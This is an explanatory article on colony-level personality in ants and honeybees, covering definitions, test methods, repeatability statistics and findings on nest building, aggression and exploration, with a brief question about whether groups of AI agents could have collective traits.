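# Colony-level personality in ants and honeybees, and whether groups of AI agents can have traits

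## What does it mean to say that an ant or bee colony has a personality?

Biologists use the term "colony personality" for differences in collective behaviour between colonies of one species that persist over time or across situations. In one test, a researcher kills an ant by freezing it, puts the body into the nest of another colony of the same species, and watches for five minutes. The ants in one nest might spread their mandibles at the body, bite it and drag it about, while those in a second nest mostly run their antennae over it and walk on. When the researcher repeats the test a week later with fresh bodies, each colony reacts much as it did before.

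The two nests are hypothetical, but researchers do use this procedure. In *Characterizing the Collective Personality of Ant Societies*, Scharf and colleagues (2012) made eleven counts per trial of the ants touching or attacking the intruder, and scored each colony by the share of those contacts that were aggressive. They used dead intruders so that the intruder's behaviour could not vary between nests. Modlmeier (2012), in *The influence of individual and colony level variation in behavior*, describes a longer trial with *Temnothorax longispinosus*, an ant so small that a whole colony can live in an acorn. Twenty colonies encountered dead intruders twice, four to five months apart. The colonies that were more aggressive in the first round were also more aggressive in the second, although on average more than half of the workers in the second round had become adults since the first.

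### What a colony is

Ants and honeybees are eusocial, which means that the adults rear the brood together, adult generations overlap, and some members reproduce while the rest do not (Bengston and Jandt 2014, *The development of collective personality*). In most ant species only the queens lay the eggs that become workers. The workers are sterile or nearly so, though in many species they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. The queen depends on the workers for food and defence, and the more food they bring in, the more workers she can produce. A *Temnothorax* colony has a few dozen to a few hundred ants, while a colony of the black garden ant *Lasius niger* averages about 14,000.

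Some workers nurse the brood, some guard the nest and some forage. In honeybees, a worker's job depends on her age, with young bees working inside the hive and older ones flying out for food. In some ants it also depends on body size. The soldiers of one leafcutter species are more than ten times as large as the smallest nurses. In most ant species, though, workers look alike whatever job they do.

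No individual directs a colony, not even the queen, who does little except lay eggs once the colony is established. *Personality in social insects* (Pinter-Wollman, 2012) gives the example of the red harvester ant, a seed-eater of the arid south-western United States. A worker waiting inside the nest meets foragers returning with seeds, and the rate at which they return determines whether she goes out herself. Together, thousands of these responses determine whether the colony forages heavily or stays in on a given day.

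A colony also reproduces as a unit. It raises new queens that leave to found their own colonies or, in honeybees, it splits and a swarm leaves to find a new home. In this view, the colony's offspring are new colonies, and newly hatched workers are part of its growth. Jandt, Bengston and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioural syndromes and social insects*, compare the queen to a body's germ cells and the workers to its other cells, which keep the body alive but don't contribute directly to the next generation. The term superorganism describes a colony as a single living unit because its members work and reproduce through the whole.

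The comparison between a colony and a body is good, but it does not fit everywhere. Marting (2018), in *Collective Personality in the Azteca-Cecropia Mutualism*, describes tropical *Azteca* ants whose queens often found a colony together inside one hollow segment of a tree. The queens cooperate until their colony controls the tree and then fight to the death until one is left, which the cells of a body do not normally do.

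### What the word personality covers

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, use "personality" to mean differences in behaviour between individuals that stay consistent over time or across situations. This definition does not require feelings, motives or some idea of oneself, which personality involves in ordinary speech. For example, some great tits explore a new place quickly and others slowly, and the same birds are fast or slow when tested again.

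"Bold" and "aggressive" are labels for measurements. *A proactive–reactive syndrome affects group success in an ant species* (Blight, Albet Díaz-Mariblanca and colleagues, 2015) calls an ant colony bold if the first eight ants to enter a plastic tube leading to an unfamiliar arena spent little time in the tube, and shy if they lingered. The test doesn't measure whether it feels like anything to be those ants, or that colony. Marting, who spent long field seasons with *Azteca* colonies in Panama, found some that barely responded to any disturbance and others that went, in his phrase, "full-throttle". He could measure how consistently the unresponsive colonies behaved, but he said of their behaviour in Arizona State University's *Snobs and slobs* (2017), "It's hard to measure their intent, whether it's caution or apathy".

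By this definition, personality is comparative. Observing a single colony can show that it is predictable, but researchers must compare several to show that one is consistently more aggressive than the others. A colony can also change its behavior and keep its personality, as long as the differences between colonies last. Horna-Lowell, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Personality of ant colonies*, cite the harvester ant *Veromessor andrei*, whose colonies all forage faster in dry conditions but keep their differences in speed.

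Colony personality means differences between colonies in collective behaviour that persist over time or across situations. Worker personality is defined the same way, but for the behaviour of individual workers. Horna-Lowell and colleagues explicitly present the colony definition as an extension from animals with one body to superorganisms. They use "collective behaviour" for anything a colony does through the combined actions of its workers, whether or not it does so consistently. Moving to a new nest is therefore collective behaviour even if it happens only once, but a colony begins to have a personality if it moves more readily than its neighbours year after year.

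Bengston and Jandt add that a collective personality is not necessarily the sum or average of the members' personalities. A colony could be aggressive because its individual workers are aggressive, or because they trigger aggression in one another.

A behavioural syndrome is a correlation across individuals or colonies between two or more different behaviours. For example, colonies that are more aggressive to strangers may also explore more. Many authors, including Jandt and colleagues, sometimes also use the term for consistency in a single behaviour, such as a colony's response to strangers. Marting's *Azteca* colonies have a syndrome in the first sense. He measured patrolling, exploration, and reactions to vibration, intruders and leaf damage. According to *Colony personality and plant health in the Azteca-Cecropia mutualism*, the journal version of the work, four of these five traits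 were consistent within colonies and correlated with one another across colonies, so each colony could be placed on a scale from docile to aggressive.

Modlmeier's acorn ants show why the distinction matters, because their colonies had a lasting trait but only a temporary syndrome. In the first round of tests, the more aggressive colonies also investigated unfamiliar objects more, with a correlation of about 0.5 across 27 colonies. Months later, the correlation had disappeared, although aggression had remained steady.

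### How a colony works, and how much it does

Pinter-Wollman also limits the term "colony personality" to how a colony performs and regulates its tasks, excluding how much of each task it does. She follows research on ordinary animals, in which researchers test whether an individual is more active than others both when it forages and when it chooses a mate, not whether it spends more of its time on food or on mating. Likewise, an active worker does a lot of whatever task she is on, and her personality does not depend on which tasks she does.

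Harvester ants provide an example of colony personality. Colonies of *Veromessor andrei* (formerly called *Messor andrei*) that are quick to bring in seeds are also quick to clear debris from the nest mound. If a colony had more ants nursing this month only because it had more brood, it would differ from its neighbours, but there would be no need to call that difference personality.

This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Another of Pinter-Wollman's examples is the baseline number of foragers that leave a red harvester ant nest, which looks much like an amount of foraging. It counts as personality because it correlates with the number of patrollers the colony sends out each morning before foraging starts, so the colony has a characteristic tendency to send ants outside, whatever their task. Jandt and colleagues are less strict, and include how much colonies forage, defend themselves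 or tend brood among the ways colonies differ. Both usages appear throughout the literature, and a measurement from one task alone cannot separate a general tendency from the amount of that task a colony does. For example, a heavy honey store might reflect a vigorous colony or just one with many foragers.

### Species, colonies, castes and workers

Social insects differ at several levels at once, and a difference at one level is easy to mistake for a difference at another.

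In *Species-specific behavioural responses to environmental variation*, Menges, Rohovsky and colleagues (2024) studied three ant species that nest within metres of each other in a meadow near Mainz, Germany. They tested twelve colonies of each species up to four times over one summer. *Tetramorium caespitum* was generally more aggressive than the other two, which is a difference between species. Within each species, some colonies were also consistently more aggressive than others towards ants of the same species from other colonies, and only this second finding concerns colony personality. Similarly, Africanized and European honeybees are different stocks that defend their hives differently, so comparing one hive of each shows little about how hives of the same stock differ.

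Castes such as queen, soldier and small worker differ in body type and reproductive role. Soldiers are more aggressive than other workers. A colony could therefore score high on aggression because it had raised many soldiers, or because it had unusually aggressive ants in every caste. Jandt and colleagues point out that one cannot tell which from the colony's score alone.

The remaining differences, those between workers of the same caste, are confounded by the workers' jobs. In *Myrmica* ants, patrollers are older, more aggressive and more exploratory than nurses. To distinguish worker personality from division of labour, one would want to know whether an aggressive young nurse becomes an aggressive forager. Few studies had tested this when Jandt and colleagues wrote their review.

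Consistency at one level is no guide to its strength at another. *Habitat features and colony characteristics influencing ant personality and its fitness consequences* (2020) reports on a study of *Myrmica rubra* that measured the same traits in 68 colonies and in 681 single workers. Lasting differences accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in aggression among colonies and 27 per cent among workers. (This share is called repeatability.)

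A difference in age can also be mistaken for a difference in personality. Young colonies of the red harvester ant, for example, are more aggressive to their own species than old ones. Blight and colleagues dealt with this problem by raising 27 colonies of the Mediterranean ant *Aphaenogaster senilis* under identical conditions, each starting with a queen and newly emerged workers. The colonies still came to differ in exploration, foraging and risk-taking, and these differences persisted in the 22 colonies that the team could test again eleven weeks later.

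### Where the idea came from

Biologists noticed that colonies differ long before they called those differences personality. In 1911 the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler wrote that "every ant-colony has its own peculiar idiosyncrasies of composition and behavior". Modlmeier quoted this at the front of his dissertation a century later. During that century, animal behaviour researchers mostly treated differences between individuals as noise around an average, and many behavioural ecologists avoided the word personality for animals because it sounded unscientific.

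People who worked with colonies noticed that they behaved differently from one another. Beekeepers have long bred from gentle hives, which only makes sense if gentleness is a trait that a hive has and can pass on. Researchers later bred honeybee colonies for how much pollen they stored and how promptly they removed dead larvae. With harvester ants, researchers can return to the same colony season after season. In 1991 Deborah Gordon, who has studied these ants for decades, reported that colonies differed in their foraging, and the review *Regulation of Ant Foraging* (2020) notes that such differences persist from year to year. A 1990 study by Crosland found that some colonies of an Australian ant, *Rhytidoponera confusa*, were consistently more aggressive towards outsiders than others.

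Researchers didn't describe any of this as personality until the term became respectable. Marting credits a 2004 paper in which the biologist Andrew Sih argued that researchers who compared only population averages were ignoring the variation within each population. Studies of personality in fish, birds and spiders multiplied. In 2011 Wray, Mattila and Seeley used "collective personalities" in the title of a paper on honeybee colonies. Pinter-Wollman published a review in 2012 with three hypotheses about how workers' personalities might produce a colony's. Reviews by Jandt and colleagues and by Bengston and Jandt followed in 2014.

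Jandt and colleagues argue that insect biologists had been studying behavioural syndromes for decades without always using the name. That is fair, but a difference between colonies that someone recorded only once does not meet the definition, however striking it was. For each older study, a reader has to check whether anyone measured the same colonies again.

### Two questions

Even when a colony behaves consistently in every retest, it can be unclear whether the trait belongs to the colony itself, to its current workers, or to the place where it lives. In Modlmeier's trial, each colony's score was the average of ten workers tested one at a time, away from the nest. Jandt and colleagues warn against this shortcut because the summed reactions of single ants may not represent what the whole colony would do. The acorn ants' trait did outlast many of the workers. But colonies of the harvester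 ant *V. andrei* behave consistently while they stay in one nest and differently once they move to another.

The other question is whether an agent population, a set of interacting AI agents, could have a trait of its own in the sense that an ant colony might. An AI agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, with tools, memory or messages from other agents. Developers now run such agents together in large numbers, and researchers already describe single models as cautious or agreeable.

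## How do researchers test whether a colony's behaviour is consistent?

Researchers test several colonies in the same way, wait, and then test them again. Scores always change somewhat between rounds, so the researchers need to measure how much of the difference between colonies lasts. They also have to rule out mundane explanations for a lasting difference, such as one hive having twice as many bees as another.

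### The tests

The standard test of aggression in ants uses a dead intruder. Scharf and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Collective Personality of Ant Societies*, ran it inside the nest and observed the ants through a microscope every 20 to 30 seconds. That works for colonies of a few dozen ants in a flat artificial nest. Menges and colleagues worked in a meadow with colonies of thousands, so they took 15 ants from each nest entrance and put them inside a small frame in the middle of an arena. They laid four dead workers around the frame, waited two minutes, then lifted the frame and filmed the ants for three minutes.

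To measure exploration, researchers put ants somewhere unfamiliar and record how much of it they investigate. In *Habitat features and colony characteristics influencing ant personality and its fitness consequences*, Maák and colleagues shut a single *Myrmica rubra* worker in a foil-covered tube inside a plastic box with a grid of 24 squares under the floor. After two minutes they pulled out the cork and counted how many new squares she entered in a three-minute trial. Menges and colleagues reused their arena, replaced the dead ants with eight kitchen spices, and counted how often the 15 ants touched the spices with their antennae.

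Researchers have tested how colonies move to a new nest in two ways. Scharf and colleagues put an empty nest, identical to the old one, seven centimetres away and checked it after 24 hours. A colony scored 0 if it had stayed, 1 if at least three workers but no brood were in the new nest, 2 if workers and brood were in both, and 3 if the old nest was empty. Maák and colleagues removed the roof from over a group of 20 workers and ten larvae, and timed how long the ants took to carry the last larva under a new roof. This second test measures how fast ants make a move they have to make, while Scharf's measures whether a colony will leave a good nest. A colony that does one readily might easily do the other badly.

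Honeybee researchers can test a hive from outside. Westwick and Rittschof (2026), in *Substantial variation in larval honey bee nutrition within and among Apis mellifera*, photographed the hive entrance and counted the visible bees. They then placed a strip of filter paper at the entrance, treated with three microlitres of diluted isopentyl acetate, the main active ingredient of the alarm pheromone that brings bees out to defend the hive. One minute later they took a second photograph. Each colony's score was the second count minus the first. Among the 18 colonies they kept for further study, scores ranged from −18, where bees had retreated, to 165.

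Some of these tests involve the whole colony and others only a sample of workers. Jandt and colleagues distrust sampling a few workers and suggest making two whole colonies compete for scarce food or a nest site. But each colony's score then depends partly on its opponent.

### Repeatability

The usual measure of consistency is repeatability, R, the share of variation due to lasting differences:

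R = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

Variance (V) measures how widely scores spread around their average. V_between is the variance among the colonies' long-run averages, and V_within is the variance of a single colony's scores from one test to the next. Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009) explain in *The repeatability of behaviour* that R is high when subjects behave consistently and also differ from one another. If all colonies were equally and steadily aggressive, R would therefore be near zero.

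Suppose four colonies meet a dead intruder twice, a week apart, and the researcher records the percentage of contacts that are aggressive. (The figures are invented.)

| Colony | Week 1 | Week 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 35 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 60 |

Each colony's two scores are 10 points apart. The variance of two scores is half the square of their difference, so V_within is 50. The variance of the four averages is 375, but some of that is due to chance, because the variance of an average of two scores includes half of the within-colony variance. Subtracting that half, 25, leaves a V_between of 350, so R is 350/(350 + 50), or about 0.88.

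If the averages were the same but each colony's scores were 30 points apart, V_within would be 450, V_between would be 150, and R would drop to 0.25. This second case is closer to ordinary data. Biro and Stamps (2015), in *Using repeatability to study physiological and behavioural traits*, put the average R in animal studies at 0.4 or less. *Repeatability for Gaussian and non‐Gaussian data* (2010) describes the rest of the variation as measurement error plus flexibility, such as a colony reacting differently when it is hungry.

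Many studies report the correlation between trials instead. In the table it is 0.86, close to R. Suppose the second week had been hot, and every colony had scored 30 points higher. The correlation would still be 0.86, because the colonies kept their positions relative to one another, but R, calculated as above, would fall to 0.20. Biro and Stamps call R calculated this way "agreement" repeatability, since it counts any change in the scores as inconsistency. If the researcher adds a term for the week, R returns to about 0.84, and they call this "consistency" repeatability. The second version is usually the right one for colony personality, because a heatwave that affects all colonies equally doesn't change the differences between them. It seems necessary for honeybees, since Westwick and Rittschof warn against comparing raw alarm scores across places or dates but say that the rank order of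 colonies often holds.

Scharf and colleagues also calculated Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of the trials taken together. For two trials with equal variance and a correlation of r, it is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.4 gives an alpha of 0.57. Alpha is useful to researchers who plan to average the two trials, but it will be higher than R for the same data, so an alpha from one study can't be compared directly with an R from another. Scharf's team also gave each colony a stability score, and found that colonies that were steady in one behaviour were not especially steady in the others.

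A mixed model is a regression that estimates the lasting differences between subjects together with the effects of things like temperature and date. It can account for workers being grouped in colonies and tested repeatedly, even when some tests are missing. It can also allow each colony its own trend over time, which neither a correlation nor alpha can do. If some colonies grow more aggressive over a summer while others calm down, R depends on the day, and no single value describes how well the differences last. Of 41 papers that Biro and Stamps reviewed, 39 per cent tested for a change over time shared by all subjects, and only 15 per cent tested whether subjects changed differently. Detecting such differences reliably can take nearly a thousand measurements.

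### What averaging does

A colony's score is often the average of many workers, and averaging changes the numbers a great deal. Write a worker's score as the sum of her colony's lasting average and her own deviation from it. Suppose that colony identity explains 10 per cent of the variation among workers and that the other 90 per cent lies between workers of the same colony. When a researcher averages n workers, the colony's part is the same in all of them and does not shrink. The workers' deviations partly cancel. If they are independent, the variance of their sum is n times that of one deviation, and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the average is 0.90/n. The reliability of the colony score, meaning the share of its variance that comes from real colony differences, is then

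0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90/n)

One worker gives 0.10, ten give 0.53, and fifty give about 0.85 (0.10/0.118). *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a paper on study design, uses the same reasoning to show that averaging helps most when single measurements agree poorly.

A colony's score can therefore be very stable even though knowing a worker's colony tells you little about that worker. Suppose one colony is one standard deviation more aggressive than the average colony and another is one standard deviation less aggressive. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random ant from the first would be more aggressive than a random ant from the second about 68 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. But the average of fifty ants from the first would almost always be higher than the average of fifty from the second. A colony can be aggressive without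 its individual ants being aggressive, despite the 0.85, and the difference between colonies can still matter when it accounts for only 10 per cent of the variation.

The derivation assumes that the workers' deviations are independent, which they often aren't. If someone knocked the nest before the test, all fifty workers would be agitated together, and averaging their scores would not remove the effect. If such shared, temporary effects account for another 5 per cent of the variation, the reliability with fifty workers drops from 0.85 to 0.60, and even an unlimited number of workers could not raise it above 0.67. To raise it further, the researcher has to test the colony again on other days.

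### Correlations that differ between levels

A behavioural syndrome, a correlation between different behaviours, can also look different at the colony level and at the worker level. This invented example has three colonies of three workers each, and both columns list the workers' scores in the same order.

| Colony | Workers' aggression | Workers' exploration | Colony averages |
|---|---|---|---|
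| A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 and 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 6, 5 | 5 and 6 |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 10, 9, 8 | 8 and 9 |

The correlation between aggression and exploration is +1 across colonies, because the more aggressive colonies explore more, but −1 among the workers within each colony. This could happen if colony C was well fed and its ants did more of everything, while in each nest the ants that fought intruders left the exploring to others. Pooling the nine workers and ignoring their colonies gives a correlation of +0.8, which would lead someone to conclude that aggressive ants tend to be explorers, although this is false in all three nests.

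Maák and colleagues used a mixed model with several behaviours as outcomes to estimate correlations separately among colonies, among workers and within individual workers. None of the correlations clearly changed sign between colonies and workers. Aggression and exploration had a correlation of 0.35 among workers and 0.28 among colonies, but the plausible range for the colony estimate was wide, from −0.23 to 0.54. The largest contrast between levels was in movement and exploration. Workers that generally moved more also tended to explore more, with a correlation of 0.91, but a given worker did not explore more on occasions when she moved more than usual (0.02). Measurement error pulls the within-worker correlation towards zero, so the true gap may be smaller.

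### Errors that create or hide a colony trait

The most basic error is to count workers as if they were independent colonies. Suppose a researcher tests 500 ants, fifty from each of ten colonies, and colony identity explains 10 per cent of the variation. Those 500 ants give an estimate of the species' average about as precise as 85 unrelated ants would. For any question about why colonies differ, the sample size is ten. If five of the colonies came from a forest and five from a meadow, an analysis that treated the ants as independent could easily mistake ordinary differences between colonies for an effect of habitat. Published sample sizes are easy to misread in the same way. The 681 worker measurements in *Habitat features and colony characteristics influencing ant personality and its fitness consequences* came from 227 workers in 23 colonies, with each worker tested three times.

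Colony size is a particular problem for the alarm test, which counts bees. A hive with twice the population may send twice as many to the entrance even if each bee is no readier to defend it, and because a big hive is usually still big a week later, the difference will reappear when the test is repeated. Scharf and colleagues scored the share of contacts that were aggressive, which removes the most direct effect of numbers, and found no relation between colony size and any of the four behaviours they measured. But in Maák's study, where colonies ranged from 219 to 5,964 workers, ants from larger colonies were more aggressive. Groups from larger colonies also moved their larvae faster, although every group in that test had exactly 20 workers, so something about coming from a large colony must have mattered besides the number of ants present. *Intraspecific Variation among Social Insect Colonies*,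 a study of fire ants, standardised colony size by making three experimental colonies of about 1,300 workers from each of 15 source colonies.

Seasonal changes in behaviour can hide a real colony trait or make one appear where there is none. In the meadow Menges and colleagues studied, *Lasius niger* colonies grew more aggressive toward their own species until mid-July and then less so. If a researcher tests all colonies on the same dates and leaves the date out of the model, this shared rise and fall lowers R. If she tests one colony every July and its neighbour every September, a seasonal difference can look like a lasting difference between the colonies. Menges and colleagues ran one kind of test a day, on every colony, in random order. Even so, the seasonal pattern may differ from year to year. At the same site, the ants' hunger for honey increased over the season in 2020, which was drier,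 and decreased in 2021.

The ants of a colony share a box, its humidity and its food, and the colony usually goes back to the same box between tests. Scharf's team kept their colonies under standard conditions for about a year and a half, and estimated that by then more than half of the workers had emerged in the laboratory. This reduces the differences that colonies bring from the field, but the effect of a damp corner in one box would still look like a trait of that colony. The fire ant researchers kept each of their experimental colonies in its own tray. If three groups from one source colony behave alike in three trays, the trays are unlikely to be the reason, but the conditions the ants shared before the split could be, because the effects of a nest can last.

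Observers can cause the same problem as boxes. Two people scored Scharf's colonies, and each colony had the same observer throughout, so a change of observer couldn't be mistaken for a change in the colony. But if one observer was quicker to call a movement a threat, all of that person's colonies would have scored higher in both rounds. Menges's study avoided this problem by having one person score all the videos of a given test without knowing which colony they showed.

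R tends to be higher when tests are close together. Bell and colleagues found this when they combined hundreds of estimates from many species. The likely reason is that an animal tested twice in a few days is in much the same condition both times. *Sex-specific but not urbanisation-related behavioural differences in a wolf spider, Pardosa alacris* lists hunger, stress and after-effects of the first trial as things that can be mistaken for personality over short gaps. Bell's team deliberately excluded colonies and other groups, so their result may not apply to them, but one honeybee study fits the pattern. *Descriptive Analysis of the Varroa Non-Reproduction Trait in Honey Bee Colonies* measured how often parasitic mites failed to reproduce in a colony's brood. R was 0.43 for measurements ten days apart and 0.17 for measurements spread over a year. The drop is probable but not certain, because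 each figure has a standard error of about 0.1. Worker turnover is another reason to expect a drop in colonies, since most of the workers are the same after a week but few are after a year.

Quick repeats can also change the behaviour being tested. Maák's workers, tested on three successive days, walked less each time. An arena is unfamiliar only on the first test, and *Novelty at second glance*, a meta-analysis of tests with unfamiliar objects, found that most short-term studies use a different object for the repeat. With colonies, researchers can instead draw a new sample of workers for each test. Menges and colleagues used the same eight spices all summer but collected a new sample of 15 ants each time, so probably few of the ants had met the spices before.

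Finally, most studies have too few colonies to measure R well. Biro and Stamps calculate that estimating an R of 0.4 with reasonable precision takes about 100 subjects tested five times each, or 250 tested twice. They were writing about individual animals, and colonies are harder to obtain. For the speed of moving nest, Maák and colleagues estimated an R of 0.41 from 23 colonies, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.64, so the colonies' speed could be anywhere from slightly to strongly consistent. Choosing only extreme colonies also inflates R. Westwick and Rittschof kept the nine most and nine least aggressive of 36 hives, which was sensible for their study of larval food, but an R calculated from those 18 would be too high for hives in general. With 12 colonies tested twice, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If the true correlation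 were 0.4, most studies of that size would not detect it, and the few that did would considerably overestimate it.

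## Which traits are consistent in ant colonies?

Ant colonies differ most reliably in how they build and repair their nests, although researchers have tested this in only two closely related species. Colonies also show lasting differences in aggression towards ants of their own species, and these have been found in more species, with one prominent exception. Results conflict for exploration, partly because researchers use the word for several different measurements.

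### Building, repairing and moving nests

Scharf and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Collective Personality of Ant Societies*, tested 50 colonies of *Temnothorax nylanderi*, a European forest ant that lives in small cavities in rotting wood. They tested four behaviours in each colony twice, a week apart. In one test they presented a dead intruder, and in another an empty spare nest. In a third, they put three mouldy ant corpses into the nest and timed how long the ants took to carry the first one out. In the fourth, they widened the nest entrance from 3 to 15 millimetres, supplied a millilitre of fine sand, and photographed how much of the gap the ants had blocked after two days.

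Nest repair was the most consistent of the four behaviours. The published test statistics correspond to a correlation between the two trials of about 0.68 for nest repair, 0.50 for moving nest, 0.33 for corpse removal and 0.22 for aggression. Only the correlation for aggression is not statistically significant (P = 0.13, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong 13 times in 100). In the nest repair trials, colonies blocked an average of 53 per cent of the entrance with sand the first time and 32 per cent the second, but those that had blocked the most before still tended to block the most.

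For *Temnothorax rugatulus ant colonies consistently vary in nest structure across time*, DiRienzo and Dornhaus (2017) collected 18 colonies of this rock ant near Tucson, Arizona, where it nests in narrow gaps between stones and walls them off. In the laboratory, each colony had 12 days to build a nest between two glass slides set 1.5 millimetres apart, using four grams of tiny ceramic stones. The researchers then moved the ants to fresh slides to start again, until they had 70 nests, about four from each colony. Half the time, a lid on the colony's box made the air inside damper and stiller.

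All the colonies tended to build bigger walls under the lid, but some were heavy builders with or without it. Repeatability was 0.52 for the area the wall covered, 0.48 for the weight of stones and 0.33 for the space enclosed. These figures are adjusted for the numbers of workers and brood, so a colony could not score as a heavy builder just by being large. Repeatability was only 0.15 for the length of the wall, too low to distinguish from zero with 18 colonies. This may be because no wall could be longer than the edges of the slides.

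In Scharf's colonies, willingness to move to a new nest stayed consistent for at least a week. In the *Myrmica rubra* colonies of Maák and colleagues, the speed of a forced move was the most repeatable trait (R = 0.41). However, larger colonies moved faster, and R was not adjusted for colony size, so some of that consistency may reflect lasting differences in size.

### Aggression

Scharf's team suggest that aggression and corpse removal were less consistent because they depend on a few specialist workers. If some of those ants die between trials, or get better at the job, the colony's score changes. Moving nest takes many more ants, and in a related species about a third of the colony helps recruit the others. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not track which ants did what, and other studies do not fit it well.

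The acorn ants that Modlmeier studied belong to the same genus, and their colonies stayed consistent in aggression despite heavy worker turnover. Menges and colleagues also found that aggression was the most repeatable trait in all three meadow species they studied, *Formica rufibarbis*, *Lasius niger* and *Tetramorium caespitum*. If the death of a few specialists made a colony's aggression unstable, aggression should have been among the least repeatable traits over a whole summer.

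The tests may explain the difference. Menges's team and Modlmeier each tested a fixed number of workers, while Scharf's result depended on which ants happened to meet the intruder. In the first round, the typical colony in Scharf's study was aggressive in only about 12 per cent of contacts. Eleven quick counts of such uncommon behaviour give a noisy score, which lowers the correlation between trials.

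Aggression also depends on the opponent. In the meadow, colonies of all three species differed consistently over time in how they treated dead ants of their own species from elsewhere. *F. rufibarbis* colonies differed just as consistently when the dead ants were *Lasius* or *Tetramorium*, but *L. niger* and *T. caespitum* colonies showed no consistent differences towards the other species. A colony that reliably attacks its own species is therefore not necessarily aggressive in general.

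In *M. rubra*, aggression had the lowest colony repeatability of the five traits, 0.13, compared with 0.41 for moving nest. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the one for aggression is a share of the variation among single workers' scores, whereas the moving test scored a group of 20 as a unit. By the averaging formula, the mean score of the 12 workers that Maák and colleagues took from each colony would have a reliability of about 0.64, provided that the workers' deviations were independent. Colonies did differ in aggression, but these differences were small compared with those between ants.

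The full title of Scharf's paper ends with "Aggressive Colonies Do Not Abandon Their Home", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The correlation between aggression and moving was about −0.25 and fell short of significance (P = 0.077). The main support for the title came from a factor analysis, which combines correlated measurements into a smaller number of scales. Aggression and moving had opposite signs in the first scale, which accounted for 36 per cent of the variation in the four behaviours. But four unrelated behaviours would give scales of 25 per cent each in a very large sample, and in a sample of 50 the first would be higher by chance. The same colonies were also not consistently aggressive, which makes it hard to base a colony personality on aggression. Unreliable scores weaken correlations, so there could be a real trade-off stronger than −0.25, but another experiment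 would have to show it.

### Exploration and foraging

The most thorough study of foraging, Bockoven and colleagues' *Intraspecific Variation among Social Insect Colonies*, used 33 wild colonies of the red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, from Texas and Mississippi. The researchers made two experimental colonies of about 2,000 workers from each wild colony. They counted how many ants gathered at a dead cricket on the floor, how many gathered at a cricket on top of a 30-centimetre stick, how many were walking around outside the nest, and how many climbed an unfamiliar structure made from an index card. For the next five weeks, they put all the food for one colony of each pair on top of sticks and all the food for the other on the floor. They then repeated the tests.

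At the start, the most active colonies sent more than 40 times as many workers to a cricket as the least active. Over the five weeks, the correlation between first and second scores was 0.46 for the cricket on the floor, 0.43 for activity outside the nest, 0.35 for exploring the card and 0.32 for the cricket on the stick. Climbing for food during those weeks made little difference to these results. The paper calls the correlations high, but "moderate" would be fairer, because even in the strongest case the first score accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the second. Some colonies became more active over the five weeks and others less, and the two halves of one original colony tended to change in the same direction, so the way a colony changes may also be characteristic of it.

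Bockoven's team also raised colonies from single queens in the laboratory, so the workers in each colony were sisters. They tested three groups from each of 15 such families. Family explained 45 to 50 per cent of the variation in behaviour, which the team treats as a rough estimate of heritability. This estimate is too high, because with so few groups per family, chance alone would account for about 30 per cent. Families still differed more than expected by chance in exploration (P = 0.004) and activity (P = 0.04), while the difference in recruitment to food narrowly missed significance.

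Other ants show less consistency. In *Colony size, nestmate density and social history shape behavioural variation* (2020), Somogyi, Tartally and colleagues tested 22 small laboratory colonies of *Formica fusca* up to four times, about eight days apart. They connected each nest to a circular arena that held two pieces of lead and two drops of sugar water, and filmed it for 40 minutes. Two of the nine measurements they analysed were repeatable: the number of times ants entered the arena (R = 0.32) and how soon the first ant went home (R = 0.22). The ants' visits to the lead and the sugar water, and their contacts with one another, were not clearly repeatable.

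Menges and colleagues measured exploration by contact with unfamiliar spices and found no repeatable exploration in any of the three meadow species. This conflicts with earlier work on one of those species, *L. niger*. The review *Regulation of Ant Foraging* reports that *L. niger* colonies vary consistently in exploration and that the more exploratory ones find and exploit food faster.

With 12 colonies of each species, though, the meadow study would miss a true R of 0.2 more than half the time. Temperature also made consistent differences between colonies harder to detect, because all three species touched the spices more in warm weather.

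The results may also conflict because researchers measured different behaviors. The number of ants that leave the nest or enter a new place has mostly been repeatable, but how much they inspect unfamiliar objects mostly hasn't, including lead, spices and the objects Modlmeier gave his acorn ants. This might be because colonies have a general tendency to send workers outside, as Pinter-Wollman argues for harvester ants. There are so few studies that the pattern could be a coincidence, and the fire ants on their index card are a partial exception.

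Blight and colleagues offer another explanation. They found fairly consistent exploration in *Aphaenogaster senilis*, but they tested only workers that were already outside the nest. Modlmeier picked acorn ants at random from the whole colony. A random sample contains a different mix of nurses and foragers each time, which could make a consistent colony look inconsistent.

Foraging in the meadow was highly repeatable in *F. rufibarbis*, less so in *L. niger* and not at all in *T. caespitum*. Menges's team put a drop of honey at the nest entrance and counted the ants on it half an hour later, so large colonies had an advantage every time. *T. caespitum* eats more seeds than the other two species and rarely came for the honey in large numbers, so the null result is weak evidence of how consistently it forages. The fire ant study removed the advantage of large colonies by giving every colony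 the same weight of workers.

### Bold colonies and cautious colonies

Some researchers think that these traits are correlated, so that a colony can be bold or cautious overall. Bengston and Dornhaus (2014), in *Be meek or be bold*, looked for such a behavioural syndrome in *T. rugatulus*, the wall-building rock ant. They combined field and laboratory tests of foraging effort, responses to different foods, activity, response to threat and aggression, and concluded that some colonies are consistently more risk-prone than others. According to Bockoven's team, the risk-averse colonies put a lot of effort into foraging but stayed close to the nest and were not aggressive. General activity did not correlate with the other behaviours.

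Bengston and Dornhaus collected data across the ant's North American range. Asher (2015) reports in *Ants have group-level personalities, study shows*, a news story for *Science*, that northern colonies were generally more aggressive, perhaps because they have a shorter foraging season. This difference between populations could produce a correlation across the whole range even if neighbouring colonies showed none, so the most important comparison for colony personality is between colonies from the same place.

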